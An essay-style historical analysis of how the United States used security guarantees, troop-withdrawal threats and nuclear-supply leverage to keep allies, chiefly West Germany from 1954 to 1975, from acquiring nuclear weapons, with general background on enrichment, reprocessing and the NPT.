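# Security guarantees as leverage to keep allies from acquiring nuclear weapons

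## Why a protected state may still want its own bomb

A security guarantee is a promise by one state, the guarantor, to defend another, its ally, if a third state attacks it. During the Cold War the United States gave such promises to most of Western Europe and to several governments in East Asia and the Pacific, mainly to deter the Soviet Union, China and North Korea. Creedon (2026) notes in *Extended Nuclear Deterrence* that the promises were also meant to dissuade the allies from developing their own nuclear weapons. West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan all took steps towards a bomb despite having American protection, though none finished one. American officials responded by offering firmer protection, warning that protection might end, and using their control over the reactors, fuel and loans that the allies needed.

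### What a guarantee promises

The treaties bind the guarantor more loosely than the word "guarantee" suggests. Article 5 of NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty* (1949), which West Germany joined in 1955, treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, but commits each member only to "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Each member therefore decides for itself whether to send troops. In the *Mutual Defense Treaty* (1954) with Taiwan, reproduced by the USC US-China Institute, the United States declared that it would act against the common danger "in accordance with its constitutional processes", which leaves Congress a say.

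The 1953 treaty with South Korea carries the same qualification. When the Senate approved it by 81 votes to 6, Time pointed out that it allowed the United States to keep troops in the country but did not require it to. About 28,500 American troops are there today, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-South Korea Alliance* (2026), but a president could bring them home without breaking any treaty. It is also legally easy to leave the alliances altogether. Either party could end the Taiwanese treaty a year after giving notice, and the Korean text in "The World and Japan" Database (1953) has an identical clause. NATO's members have been free to leave on a year's notice since 1969.

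In *Atomic Assurance*, the political scientist Lanoszka (2018) starts from the observation that no world government exists to make a guarantor honour its word, so in principle nobody should believe security guarantees. Other scholars, whose work he reviews, answer that breaking a public treaty harms the guarantor. A state that deserts one ally will find it harder to recruit others, and its adversaries may test its remaining commitments. Democratic leaders have also worked to win political support for ratifying the treaty, which suggests they meant it. These harms are real, but the guarantor would suffer them after the ally had already lost its war, so a government thinking about its own survival may take little comfort from them.

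A promise to defend an ally is hardest to believe when it involves nuclear weapons. Extended deterrence means deterring an attack on an ally by threatening to respond on its behalf, if necessary with nuclear weapons. Van Hooft (2026), in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, attributes the difficulty to unequal stakes, since a war would threaten the survival of the ally and probably of the attacker, but not of the guarantor an ocean away. Washington risked little by making the threat as long as the Soviet Union could not reach American cities. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 showed that Soviet rockets could threaten the United States itself. An American president who answered an attack on Hamburg with nuclear weapons would then have been inviting a strike on New York, and European governments had good reason to wonder whether any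 president would do it.

American planners tried to make the promise of protection more credible by stationing troops in allied countries. To explain why allies watch troop numbers so closely, Lanoszka retells a remark by the French general Ferdinand Foch. Asked before the First World War how many British troops France needed, Foch replied that one private would be enough, and that the French would make sure he died. Stationing troops commits the guarantor in advance, since an attack on the ally is then also an attack on the guarantor's soldiers. The troops may also deny the enemy a quick victory before anyone has to decide about nuclear weapons. In Lanoszka's account, allies value these conventional forces more than declarations, and even more than American nuclear weapons on their soil. Creedon puts the number of those weapons at more than 7,000 in Western Europe by 1966 and at a peak of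 roughly 1,000 in South Korea in the mid-1960s.

An exchange in Seoul in mid-1977 supports Lanoszka's argument. A South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States could prevent a weapons programme by giving South Korea the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The ambassador thought this made no sense because South Korea already had one, through a treaty and American nuclear weapons in the country. The only change was President Jimmy Carter's plan to withdraw American ground troops.

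### Abandonment and entrapment

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Snyder (1984) described a tension in alliances between the fears of abandonment and entrapment, concepts he credited to an earlier book by Michael Mandelbaum. The ally fears that the guarantor will abandon it by failing to defend it or by leaving the alliance. The guarantor fears entrapment, because an ally that feels sure of support may press its quarrels harder and drag the guarantor into an unwanted war. Measures that reduce one fear tend to increase the other. The Korean treaty reflects both fears. It allowed but did not require the United States to station troops in South Korea, which did nothing to reassure the South Koreans. It also did not oblige the United States to back a South Korean attempt to take the North by force.

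Snyder added that a state can restrain its ally by threatening not to fight for it, and that it bargains best with the ally when its commitment is weak and ambiguous. Against an adversary, however, it needs a firm and explicit commitment. A guarantor that wants to use protection as leverage therefore has some reason to keep its promise vague, but a vague promise is one of the things that make an ally consider building a bomb. The guarantor's troops ease this tension a little. Lanoszka argues that joint planning and exercises let the guarantor see what the ally's army is preparing for and object in time, though he warns against expecting too much of this.

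An ally that fears abandonment is drawn to having its own nuclear arsenal because it could then deter an attacker without anyone else's consent. To the guarantor, the same arsenal means that a second state could start a nuclear war. According to van Hooft, American leaders worried that each new nuclear state would prompt others to follow, and that allied arsenals would bring accidents, blackmail and a loss of American influence. President Dwight Eisenhower, however, saw some merit in letting European allies have nuclear weapons, because the United States could then have brought troops home. His successors took time to conclude that several small nuclear powers were more dangerous than a costly guarantee.

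### How many protected states were tempted

A security guarantee does not always remove a state's wish for a bomb. Of twenty-seven states under American protection during the Cold War, twelve explored or pursued nuclear weapons, according to a count in Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) that Miller (2016) reports in *Article Review 50*. The twelve include Britain, France, West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, which had large contingents of American troops and American nuclear weapons on their territory. Miller remarks that reassurance should have been most likely to work in these states.

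By Lanoszka's count, about thirty states have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945. More than half were aligned with the United States, while only China, North Korea and Romania had defensive alliances with the Soviet Union. By the 1970s, five of NATO's fourteen allies had considered them, compared with one of the seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance.

These comparisons are rough. If a second Warsaw Pact member had shown interest, the Soviet figure would have doubled. They also don't show that American protection caused the interest, since Washington tended to protect states that were under threat, and many of those were rich enough to consider a weapons programme. The counts also depend on what a researcher accepts as evidence. Lanoszka complains that the standard datasets include Indonesia because of its leaders' statements but leave out Japan, Italy and West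 Germany, which sought the means to make bomb material. West Germany is especially hard to classify. A chart in the Wilson Center's *Strategic Gossip* shows that the major studies disagree on whether it pursued nuclear weapons at all. Lanoszka's table lists no years of weapons activity for it, only the operation of sensitive fuel plants from 1964. Without West Germany, Gerzhoy's list would still include eleven states.

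Few of the states tempted to build a bomb built one. In October 1960 John F. Kennedy, then a presidential candidate, warned of signs that ten, fifteen or twenty countries would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. By then, five had tested a weapon: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Britain and France are the only NATO members besides the United States to have become nuclear powers. Any explanation has to account for both why so many protected states were interested and why nearly all of them stopped.

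### Two routes to bomb material

Getting the explosive material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, according to *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, a textbook from the US Brookhaven National Laboratory (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019). Either of two materials can be used, and each is produced by a different industrial process.

Making a uranium bomb requires enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. Only seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, and nearly all the rest are uranium-238. Most power reactors use fuel with a few per cent uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 per cent. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium enriched to about 80 per cent, and weapon-grade uranium is about 90 per cent. An enrichment plant built for reactor fuel can also produce uranium for a bomb if its operators change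 how they run it.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and then decays, and it stays in the spent fuel, mixed with uranium and intensely radioactive waste. A country cannot use this plutonium in a weapon until it has a plant to separate it chemically, a process called reprocessing. A guarantor may therefore tolerate an ally's reactors for years and then react sharply to a modest order for laboratory equipment that could be used for reprocessing.

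The plant's small size is little comfort, because a bomb needs so little material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) gives this as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The US Department of Energy uses a stricter figure for plutonium, 4 kilograms. A plant that separated 8 kilograms of plutonium a year would be too small to matter to an electricity industry, but it would yield enough for one weapon a year by the IAEA's measure, or two by the American one. The chemistry is the same even if the plant is called a research facility, and its staff learn the same skills.

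Governments can also stop short of building a bomb by hedging, which means developing the ability to make one quickly without deciding to do so. Nuclear fuel plants suit this well because each step has a civilian justification. Outsiders often cannot tell whether such a plant is a hedge or part of a weapons programme, and the government that ordered it may not have decided either.

### The treaty, the inspectors and India's test

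The main legal barrier is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. All other members promise not to acquire any, and they accept safeguards, which are IAEA inspections and accounting to detect diversion of nuclear material. In return, Article IV confirms their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

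The treaty has two gaps that matter to a guarantor. It does not forbid members to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel under inspection, so a state can lawfully come close to a bomb. Any member can also withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. In addition, a state that has signed but not ratified the treaty has only limited obligations under it. South Korea signed in 1968 and West Germany in 1969, but neither completed ratification until 1975.

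Safeguards work by raising the risk of discovery. Inspectors compare a state's records with its nuclear material, and the IAEA times their visits so that a state could not divert a significant quantity between inspections. Moore calculates that cutting this threshold for plutonium from 8 kilograms to 4 would require about twice as many inspections, which the agency lacks the money to carry out. Safeguards now cover almost every state, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 182 states have comprehensive agreements. Inspectors can report suspected diversion, but they cannot stop a government that has decided to build a bomb.

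India, which never joined the NPT, showed in May 1974 that a civilian programme could lead to a nuclear explosion. Canada had agreed in 1955 to supply a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States provided its heavy water. According to Schneider's *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), a State Department cable from the day of the test, India had pledged in 1956 to use the heavy water for peaceful purposes, and Washington had sent a reminder in 1970. The Arms Control Association's *The Legacy of India's Nuclear Weapons Test* reports that India bought the design for a reprocessing plant from an American firm in 1959 and commissioned the plant at Trombay in February 1964. India described the 1974 explosion as peaceful. Most of the plutonium for it came from CIRUS, according to the Nuclear Museum.

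American policy hardened quickly after India's 1974 nuclear test. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger began a review that, according to Sarkar (2018), led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, first known as the London Club, in which exporting countries agreed on common rules for nuclear sales. ADST's *The NPT and the Aftermath of India's Nuclear Test May 1974* (2015), which draws on diplomats' recollections, describes how Congress tightened its oversight of exports and how the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 led Washington to renegotiate its nuclear agreements with its customers. American officials might earlier have treated a small reprocessing plant in an allied country as a commercial matter, but they now saw it as a possible first step toward a bomb, as the plant at Trombay had been for India.

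### Washington's three instruments

Reassurance covers the steps that make a guarantee more believable, such as stationing troops, consulting regularly and sharing military planning. These steps are meant to reduce the protected state's fear of being abandoned, and with it the wish for a bomb.

In a conditional threat of withdrawal, the protector warns an ally that it will withdraw protection if the ally continues its weapons programme and maintain it if the ally stops. This threat is central to Gerzhoy's explanation of the West German case, but Lanoszka doubts that fear of losing protection can end a programme that it started.

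The United States could also put pressure on the weapons programme through the civilian economy. It sold or licensed reactors and fuel, lent money to build power stations, and could press other suppliers to refuse a sale. An ally that depended on nuclear electricity for economic growth therefore risked losing its power stations as well as its weapons programme.

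## West Germany, 1954–1975: troops, nuclear sharing and the threat to leave

West Germany gave up the right to make nuclear weapons at home before it had an army. In the autumn of 1954, the Western allies were preparing to end their occupation and bring the country into NATO, and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer offered limits on its arms production to make its rearmament acceptable to them. The limits did not rule out getting nuclear weapons in other ways. For the next fifteen years, West German governments tried to preserve those options, and American officials tried to work out what the West Germans wanted and what would satisfy them.

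### What Adenauer renounced

In London on 3 October 1954, Adenauer pledged on West Germany's behalf "not to manufacture in its territory" any atomic, chemical or biological weapons. The pledge is annexed to the *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (German History in Documents and Images, 1954). The definition of an atomic weapon included any part or material specially designed for one, but excluded everything used for civilian purposes or research. West Germany could therefore build reactors and enrich uranium or separate plutonium for civilian use.

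The pledge covered only manufacture on West German soil. It did not stop West Germany from making weapons in another country, receiving them from an ally or sharing control over them. German History in Documents and Images overstates the pledge when it says in its introduction that Bonn renounced the "development, production, and use" of atomic weapons.

Adenauer accepted supervision by the Western European Union, a defence pact with Britain, France, Italy and the Benelux countries. He also gave up long-range missiles, large warships and strategic bombers, but the union's council could lift those bans by a two-thirds vote if NATO's supreme commander recommended it. The atomic ban had no such provision, but Adenauer later told President Kennedy that the pledge held only as long as "circumstances remain unchanged", and that John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, had agreed to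 this. According to Lanoszka, American officials who looked into the claim in 1962 could not confirm that Dulles had agreed, and they doubted that the principle had much force in international law.

In return Bonn got sovereignty and a place in NATO, and Britain promised to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the Continent. When a member of Parliament asked Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, what representations had led to the pledge, he answered "None" and called it "a voluntary act" (Hansard, 1954). Britain did choose to make the pledge, but as a concession in a bargain. West Germany had not yet joined NATO, so nobody could threaten to withdraw the alliance's protection.

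### Troop cuts and the talks with France and Italy

Within two years Adenauer had begun to doubt the American guarantee. Eisenhower's defence strategy, the New Look, relied on nuclear weapons to make up for smaller and cheaper armies. West Germans doubted that an American president would use those weapons for their sake, and feared the consequences if he did. In 1955 a NATO exercise called Carte Blanche simulated a nuclear war over allied territory. The projected West German casualties came to more than five million, and the published result caused an uproar.

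On 13 July 1956 the New York Times reported that Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to cut the US Army by a third. Adenauer sent diplomats to Washington to find out whether the cuts would affect the troops in West Germany, and wrote to Dulles that "Europe including Germany is losing confidence in the reliability of the United States". In another letter that autumn he predicted that American troops would leave Germany, and perhaps all of Europe, within three or four years. In October he made Franz Josef Strauss, until then his minister for atomic affairs, minister of defence.

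Washington responded by trying to reassure West Germany. Eisenhower decided he could not take divisions out of Europe, partly because of the effect this would have on Adenauer, and the cuts in West Germany did not happen. Adenauer still sought a second source of protection. At a press conference in February 1957, he spoke of making nuclear weapons jointly with France on French territory, which the wording of his pledge allowed. By December, West Germany, France and Italy had quietly begun a joint project. In January 1958, Adenauer won a vote in the Bundestag, the West German parliament, to let the army acquire aircraft and missiles that could carry nuclear warheads.

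Lanoszka regards the project as an attempt to develop a nuclear arsenal, though the three governments did not mean to set it against NATO. During the same months, Adenauer was privately asking the Americans for "the most modern and effective weapons". Bonn was thus pursuing both American and European weapons, and its interest in European weapons grew out of doubts about the American ones.

Charles de Gaulle ended the project in June 1958, soon after he returned to power in France. The United States had no part in that decision. American officials knew that the three governments were working together, but were unsure how far the work involved nuclear weapons. Eisenhower might not have objected had he known more. According to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, a commentary on declassified documents, he was willing to see West Germany acquire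 nuclear weapons on the principle of "one main enemy at a time".

De Gaulle's decision left Bonn in a harder position than any American warning had. A second joint project with European neighbours was unlikely, and other governments would probably have detected and condemned a purely German one. West Germany did not try again to start a weapons programme.

### American warheads and German crews

West German forces acquired a nuclear role through NATO. Miller notes that under NATO's stockpile plan they had physical access to the American nuclear weapons in their country. The Americans kept custody of the warheads, while allied units trained to deliver them. In October 1962 the State Department official Henry Owen passed on impressions from an inspection tour by Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary. He wrote in *Paul Nitze's Report on Europe* (Owen 1962) that the American and allied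 teams had first-rate training and morale, but that much of their equipment was out of date.

The arrangement let West German forces take part in a nuclear war but gave their government little say in whether one started or how the allies would fight it. Bonn wanted more say and longer-range missiles. *NATO-Atomstreitmacht und Ministerkonferenz der NATO* (Hase, 1961), a paper for the West German foreign ministry, described mobile medium-range missiles for NATO's forces in Europe as an essential concern of the government. The paper discussed an American proposal from December 1960 for a fleet of missile-carrying ships that NATO would own and control.

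Kennedy's strategy gave Bonn new reasons to doubt the American guarantee. Under "flexible response", NATO would try to meet a limited attack with conventional forces before using nuclear weapons. Strauss thought this would tempt the Soviet Union to try a limited attack, and he did not believe that a war in Central Europe would stay conventional for long. West German officials also noticed that flexible response required larger armies, which the Americans seemed to expect the Europeans to supply. As late as 1965, McNamara admitted to the West German defence minister that "there exists no rational plan for the use of nuclear weapons located in Europe".

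Kennedy worried more about a German bomb than Eisenhower had. He opposed helping the French nuclear programme partly because he expected the Germans to want the same help. In July 1962 the American embassy in Bonn found no deliberate West German intention to start a weapons programme, alone or with France, but thought some German leaders kept the possibility "at back of their minds".

In September 1962, Kennedy spoke with the British defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, on a flight out of Washington, with McNamara also on board. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Nuclear Problems in Europe* (1962), Kennedy said that if the Germans began nuclear work that broke the 1954 agreement, the United States would have to reconsider its guarantees to station forces in Europe and "might even have to haul out".

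Kennedy's statement is the closest to a conditional threat of withdrawal from these years, because it ties the troops directly to German nuclear work. But he made it to a British minister, Thorneycroft, who had just told him that London was inclined to discount the reports of German nuclear ambitions. The record shows how Kennedy was thinking, but it does not show that Bonn ever heard the warning.

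### The treaty crisis of 1963

Four months later Kennedy did raise withdrawal with a West German, but in a different dispute. At Nassau in December 1962 he had agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles, and he offered France a similar deal. Adenauer and Strauss took this to mean that the United States, Britain and France would run NATO's nuclear affairs without West Germany. West German officials complained to the Americans that the West German public now saw the country as "a satellite" and its army as an "expendable cushion".

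On 14 January 1963 de Gaulle rejected both the missile offer and Britain's application to join the European Economic Community. On 22 January he and Adenauer signed the Élysée Treaty, which promised cooperation in foreign policy, defence, the economy, education and science. The timing made it look as if West Germany was siding with France against the United States.

The treaty did not deal with nuclear weapons, but its two signatories discussed them. Lahti's dissertation, *Security Cooperation as a Way to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), reconstructs the conversation from the German record. Adenauer said that West Germany would keep its commitments, but again mentioned the condition about changed circumstances. De Gaulle predicted that Germany would one day want nuclear weapons if disarmament made no progress, and said that France would not try to stop it. Adenauer agreed with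 the analysis, adding that his country did not want the weapons unless world events forced it to get them.

French officials assured the Americans that the treaty would not lead to nuclear cooperation. A French general admitted to Henry Kissinger, then an outside adviser, that he had sounded out the Germans unofficially, but said de Gaulle opposed the idea. French officials also pointed out that France was too weak to protect West Germany if Moscow treated a German nuclear programme as a reason for war.

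The West German ambassador, Karl Heinrich Knappstein, brought Kennedy a letter from Adenauer the day after the signing. Knappstein (1963), in *Note from the German Ambassador to Washington to Gerhard Schröder*, told his foreign minister that the president had been "in a palpably bad mood". Kennedy listed what the United States had done for West Germany's sake. It had twice refused de Gaulle's proposal that three powers direct NATO, it had withheld atomic secrets from France, and it had planned a multilateral nuclear force. Bonn had now signed a treaty with a French president who had just turned against Washington.

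Kennedy then brought up the six American divisions in Europe. He said that if the Europeans believed they could defend themselves, "that was fine by him", and the Americans had no wish to stay. But he immediately added that an American withdrawal would be a catastrophe for the entire free world. He warned that if Bonn supported French anti-Americanism, it would also be catastrophic for the alliance. By the end of the meeting he had calmed down enough to say that they should wait and see how the Franco-German consultations worked in practice.

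In this warning, unlike the one Thorneycroft had heard, Kennedy did not mention a German weapons programme, and he made withdrawal depend on what Europeans believed about their own strength. An ambassador was unlikely to miss the hint, but it concerned Bonn's loyalty to NATO more than its nuclear plans.

By Lahti's account, other American officials also told the Germans not to take American policy in Europe for granted, and that ratifying the treaty unchanged "would mean Berlin's end". This was among the most serious threats Washington could make to Bonn, because West Berlin lay inside East Germany and depended on Western troops. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Germany* (1963), William Tyler, the assistant secretary of state for Europe, told the West German embassy at the end of January that the moment was grave and stressed Bonn's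 "enormous responsibility" to make its position clear. Administration officials also told reporters about Kennedy's message. In *Kennedy Warns Adenauer On Axis*, a news-agency story in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, they describe a Franco-German axis as a danger to NATO.

Kennedy's advisers disagreed about whether to threaten Bonn at all. Kennedy told them that the United States had to be able to "march out" of Europe, which he regarded as almost the only sanction he had left. He ordered a review of European policy that included the possibility of removing some troops. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, thought less had changed than Kennedy feared, and wrote in *Reflections on the January Debacle* (1963) that, from one point of view, recent events had "revealed much but changed little".

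Acheson and the American ambassador in Bonn, Walter Dowling, advised against threatening to reduce support. They said a threat would undermine the people in Bonn who were arguing that the Americans were reliable. Acheson wanted to promise that no troops would leave for secondary reasons such as cost, and to offer the Germans close, informal talks on strategy if they committed themselves to NATO. Kennedy replied that a promise to keep the troops would weaken his bargaining position.

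On 14 February he publicly gave much of the promise anyway, assuring the allies that American troops would stay in Europe as long as they were wanted. According to Papers Past's *Nuclear Arms in Europe*, he had no intention of cutting combat forces, though he confirmed that about 15,000 support troops would leave.

The West German government immediately tried to repair the relationship. It sent Karl Carstens, the senior official at the foreign ministry, to Washington. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from 5 February, he told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that de Gaulle's press conference had shocked the Germans as much as anyone, but that they had decided to go to Paris anyway. The West Germans assured the Americans that NATO remained the basis of their policy and that they had no nuclear deal with France. Kai-Uwe von Hassel, who had replaced Strauss as defence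 minister after a political scandal, promised President Kennedy that there would be no "nuclear adventures". Kennedy told senior officials in a memorandum that he still doubted Adenauer's successors would honour the 1954 pledge.

The Bundestag then gave the treaty a preamble that affirmed West Germany's ties to NATO. Bonn also renewed its agreement to buy American arms and backed a multilateral nuclear force. In return Washington offered regular staff consultations. In the autumn it promised not to withdraw troops for economic reasons, and to supply aircraft and missiles capable of carrying nuclear warheads, as long as the arms purchases continued. Dowling had already reported in April that relations had never had a stronger basis.

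Lahti concludes that the pressure worked, but also credits West German voters, who disliked anything that loosened ties with the United States, and a shift of power within Adenauer's party. The historian Marc Trachtenberg goes further, arguing that Washington helped push Adenauer out of office that year. Lanoszka rejects this because Adenauer's party had already agreed after the 1961 election that he would step down.

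The crisis is good evidence that American anger could shift West German policy on alignment. It is weaker evidence that such anger could keep the country from building a bomb, because Bonn promised not to start a weapons programme that, as far as Washington could discover, it did not have. In May 1963 the White House ordered the Central Intelligence Agency and the Atomic Energy Commission to look for signs of Franco-German nuclear cooperation, and State Department analysts found no evidence of a secret weapons programme.

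### A fleet that nobody could fire alone

The Multilateral Force (MLF) was Washington's main offer to keep West Germany from wanting its own nuclear weapons. Several NATO countries would jointly own a fleet of missile ships with multinational crews, and the United States would keep a veto over firing the missiles. Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that the fleet was partly meant to make it harder for West Germany to demand a nuclear arsenal.

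In early 1963, the U.S. Defense Department judged that West Germany had only moderate reason to seek a bomb, but could test one four or five years after deciding to. Bomb-carrying aircraft would be ready after about six years and medium-range missiles after seven. The department expected pressure for control over nuclear weapons to grow within a decade unless there was a test ban or an MLF.

Kennedy nevertheless had little faith in the fleet. He feared that it would make the Germans want nuclear weapons more, and wondered whether Europeans would pay for a force that Washington could veto. Lahti shows from records of Kennedy's meetings that he and several advisers put the MLF forward mainly as a tactic. David Bruce, the ambassador in London, said that the allies needed "a means, even a façade, of answering de Gaulle's argument" that Europe should control its own weapons. Kennedy wanted the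 proposal to look like a response to European wishes, so that the United States would not seem responsible if it failed. Other officials believed in the plan and promoted it in Europe much harder than he intended.

The Americans offered surface ships, which were cheaper than submarines and more likely to get through Congress, but easier to sink. Strauss called the idea ridiculous, but the West German government accepted it, and its conduct in the negotiations is the best evidence of what it wanted. Von Hassel asked whether each country could contribute its own national unit. McNamara refused because he did not want any more national nuclear forces. Bonn then raised no open objection to the American veto, and concentrated on preventing other European countries from each having a veto too.

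American intelligence analysts concluded later in 1963 that Bonn backed the MLF to gain equality with Britain and France, to please Washington and to tie the United States to Europe. Rusk similarly thought the allies wanted equality with each other and did not expect it with the United States. Historians disagree about Bonn's aims. Matthias Küntzel has argued that Bonn used NATO schemes throughout the 1950s and 1960s to seek the ability to start a nuclear attack on its own, while Catherine McArdle Kelleher sees a search for status and for influence over American policy. The negotiations fit Kelleher's view better, because a fleet with multinational crews and an American veto would have been a poor way to get an independent weapon. Küntzel could answer that Bonn expected the United States to give up the veto one day, and some American officials did consider hinting that it might.

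Few other governments supported the fleet. Britain wanted to preserve its own deterrent, and de Gaulle saw the plan as a way of binding Europe to the United States. The Soviet Union and its allies objected to giving West Germans any access to nuclear weapons. The Soviet diplomat Georgi Kornienko told the Americans that physical contact with the weapons would expose West Germany to "the nuclear disease". Moscow also refused to accept a non-proliferation treaty that allowed the fleet, so Washington had to choose between the fleet and the treaty.

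President Lyndon Johnson let the MLF drop between late 1964 and early 1965. It had been the main proposed solution to the problem of West Germany's nuclear status, and Johnson shared the fear behind it. In December 1964 he warned the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, that if they did not settle that status, some German teenager might grow into "a little Hitler".

Gerzhoy argues that dropping the fleet undermined American assurances and led Bonn to consider nuclear weapons again. Walt Rostow, then head of policy planning at the State Department, spent a week in West Germany and found that people felt "Lonely and Unfairly Treated". In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Policy Planning Council*, Rostow (1965) wrote that he could not remember so low a mood in twenty years of following German opinion. But he blamed many separate frustrations, listing a dispute with Israel first.

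West German politicians warned that nationalism would grow if the fleet failed. These warnings are hard to interpret because a government that wanted a share of control had good reason to make the alternative sound dangerous. In private, West German leaders told the Americans they had no intention of seeking nuclear weapons. A 1966 State Department report still listed the country as a possible nuclear power but found little reason for it to become one. The renewed interest of 1965 and 1966 looks more like a refusal to sign away the option than preparation to build a bomb.

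### Threats over money

During the same years, American officials regularly linked the troops' presence to the cost of keeping them there. Soldiers in West Germany spent dollars locally, and West Germany could exchange those dollars for American gold. The foreign-exchange cost rose from $345 million in 1956 to $749 million in 1962. Washington wanted Bonn to offset it by buying American weapons, and the two governments negotiated a series of offset agreements.

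In October 1963 Rusk publicly promised that six divisions would stay "as long as there is need for them". The day before, he had privately told von Hassel that this depended on the payments. McNamara later assured his West German counterpart that he "was making no threats", then said that the United States could not possibly bear the loss of gold if the payments stopped. Unlike Kennedy, who made his remark on the plane, Rusk and McNamara gave their warnings directly to the ministers responsible.

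American threats to withdraw troops produced promises from Bonn but not much money. Ludwig Erhard, who succeeded Adenauer in October 1963, wanted closer relations with Washington and agreed to offset the full foreign-exchange cost of American troops in West Germany. His government then cut taxes and spent more on welfare. It owed $1.14 billion under the 1964 agreement, of which it paid $267 million in the first year. Erhard's government fell in 1966, a week into new three-way talks with the Americans and the British. The resulting 1967 agreement gave Bonn easier terms, including the option of buying American Treasury bonds, and allowed the United States to withdraw 35,000 military personnel and Britain 5,000.

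Lanoszka uses the dispute to show how little economic leverage Washington had over a country that was growing rich and stood on the front line of the Cold War. The dispute also reveals a weakness in using troops as leverage, because West Germans could not count on keeping them even if they refrained from acquiring nuclear weapons. They had seen Washington consider troop cuts for budgetary reasons since 1956 and carry some out in 1967.

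### From the planning group to the treaty

After the plan for a jointly owned nuclear fleet collapsed, Washington offered consultation instead. In 1966 McNamara proposed that NATO give priority to a Nuclear Planning Group, in which countries without nuclear weapons would receive information about the alliance's arsenal and discuss how it might be used. The group had no power to make decisions, and it ended Bonn's hope for joint ownership. West Germany agreed because it had few alternatives. France left NATO's integrated command in March 1966, just as Bonn was drawing closer to the Americans and the British. The historians Badalassi and Gloriant write that, as a result, nuclear subjects became taboo between Bonn and Paris.

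The American change of course also opened the way to the NPT. Once the MLF was gone, Moscow softened its position on allied consultation, and the two superpowers began to agree on a text. West German politicians were furious. Adenauer, Strauss and the new chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger, publicly denounced the treaty with phrases including "superpower diktat" and "a Versailles of cosmic dimension". Some of their complaints were practical. West Germany had one of the world's most advanced civilian nuclear industries, and its officials feared that international inspectors would pass commercial secrets to competitors or to the Soviet Union.

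American officials suspected another motive. The National Security Archive's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), a briefing paper for Johnson's trip to Adenauer's funeral, explains Bonn's objections to the treaty as "a reluctance to relinquish for all time Germany's access to atomic military power" without some sign that Moscow would drop its opposition to German reunification. On this reading, the nuclear option was valuable even to a government that did not intend to use it, because Bonn might one day give it up in exchange for Soviet concessions.

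Washington accepted a number of German changes, some of which the Wilson Center's *The President's Trip to Germany (Chancellor Adenauer's Funeral)* (1967) records:

- Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, would carry out the international controls in West Germany.
- The treaty would run for twenty-five years at first instead of indefinitely.
- The United States declared that a future European federation could have nuclear weapons if Britain or France belonged to it.

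Rusk also pointed out, in a conversation whose record is held by the National Security Archive, that the treaty would not ban delivery systems. West German forces could therefore keep aircraft and missiles designed to carry American warheads. These concessions protected the existing arrangements inside NATO and left a slight possibility of a European nuclear force.

They did not win Kiesinger over. In January 1968 he complained to his defence council that the draft was so inflexible that it endangered the country's long-term security. The following month Rostow, by then Johnson's national security adviser, met Kiesinger's envoy Rainer Barzel, who led the chancellor's party group in parliament. Rostow told him that West Germany had to depend on collective security. If it refused to sign and decided to defend itself with its own nuclear weapons, Rostow said, it would "tear apart the Alliance"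 and "face a very difficult period during which you might well be destroyed".

Kiesinger still did not sign the treaty. He led a coalition of the Christian Democrats, their Bavarian allies and the Social Democrats, and Strauss, now finance minister and leader of the Bavarian party, threatened to bring it down over the treaty. Payne (2026) writes in *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?* that Strauss feared Germany would be "boxed in". The foreign minister, the Social Democrat Willy Brandt, favoured signing. Brandt became chancellor after the election of September 1969, and his government signed on 28 November.

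Brandt had his own reason to sign. He wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, a policy known as Ostpolitik. As proof that he meant it, the Soviet bloc asked West Germany to join the NPT, accept Poland's western border and stop shunning countries that recognised East Germany. Signing therefore helped Brandt get something from Moscow, as American officials had expected of a German government two years earlier, though he settled for better relations rather than reunification. President Richard Nixon's administration largely stayed out of the matter. According to one American document from the time, an "absence of pressure" had "substantially decreased emotional resistance in Germany".

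West Germany completed ratification of the NPT in 1975. The treaty closed the gaps that Adenauer had left in 1954, because it also bans making nuclear weapons abroad and accepting them, or control over them, from an ally. It still allowed West Germany to keep its nuclear fuel industry. By 1976 the country had seven power reactors running, twelve under construction and eight on order, and it could enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. It had also sold sensitive nuclear technology to Brazil over American objections.

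### How much the threats explain

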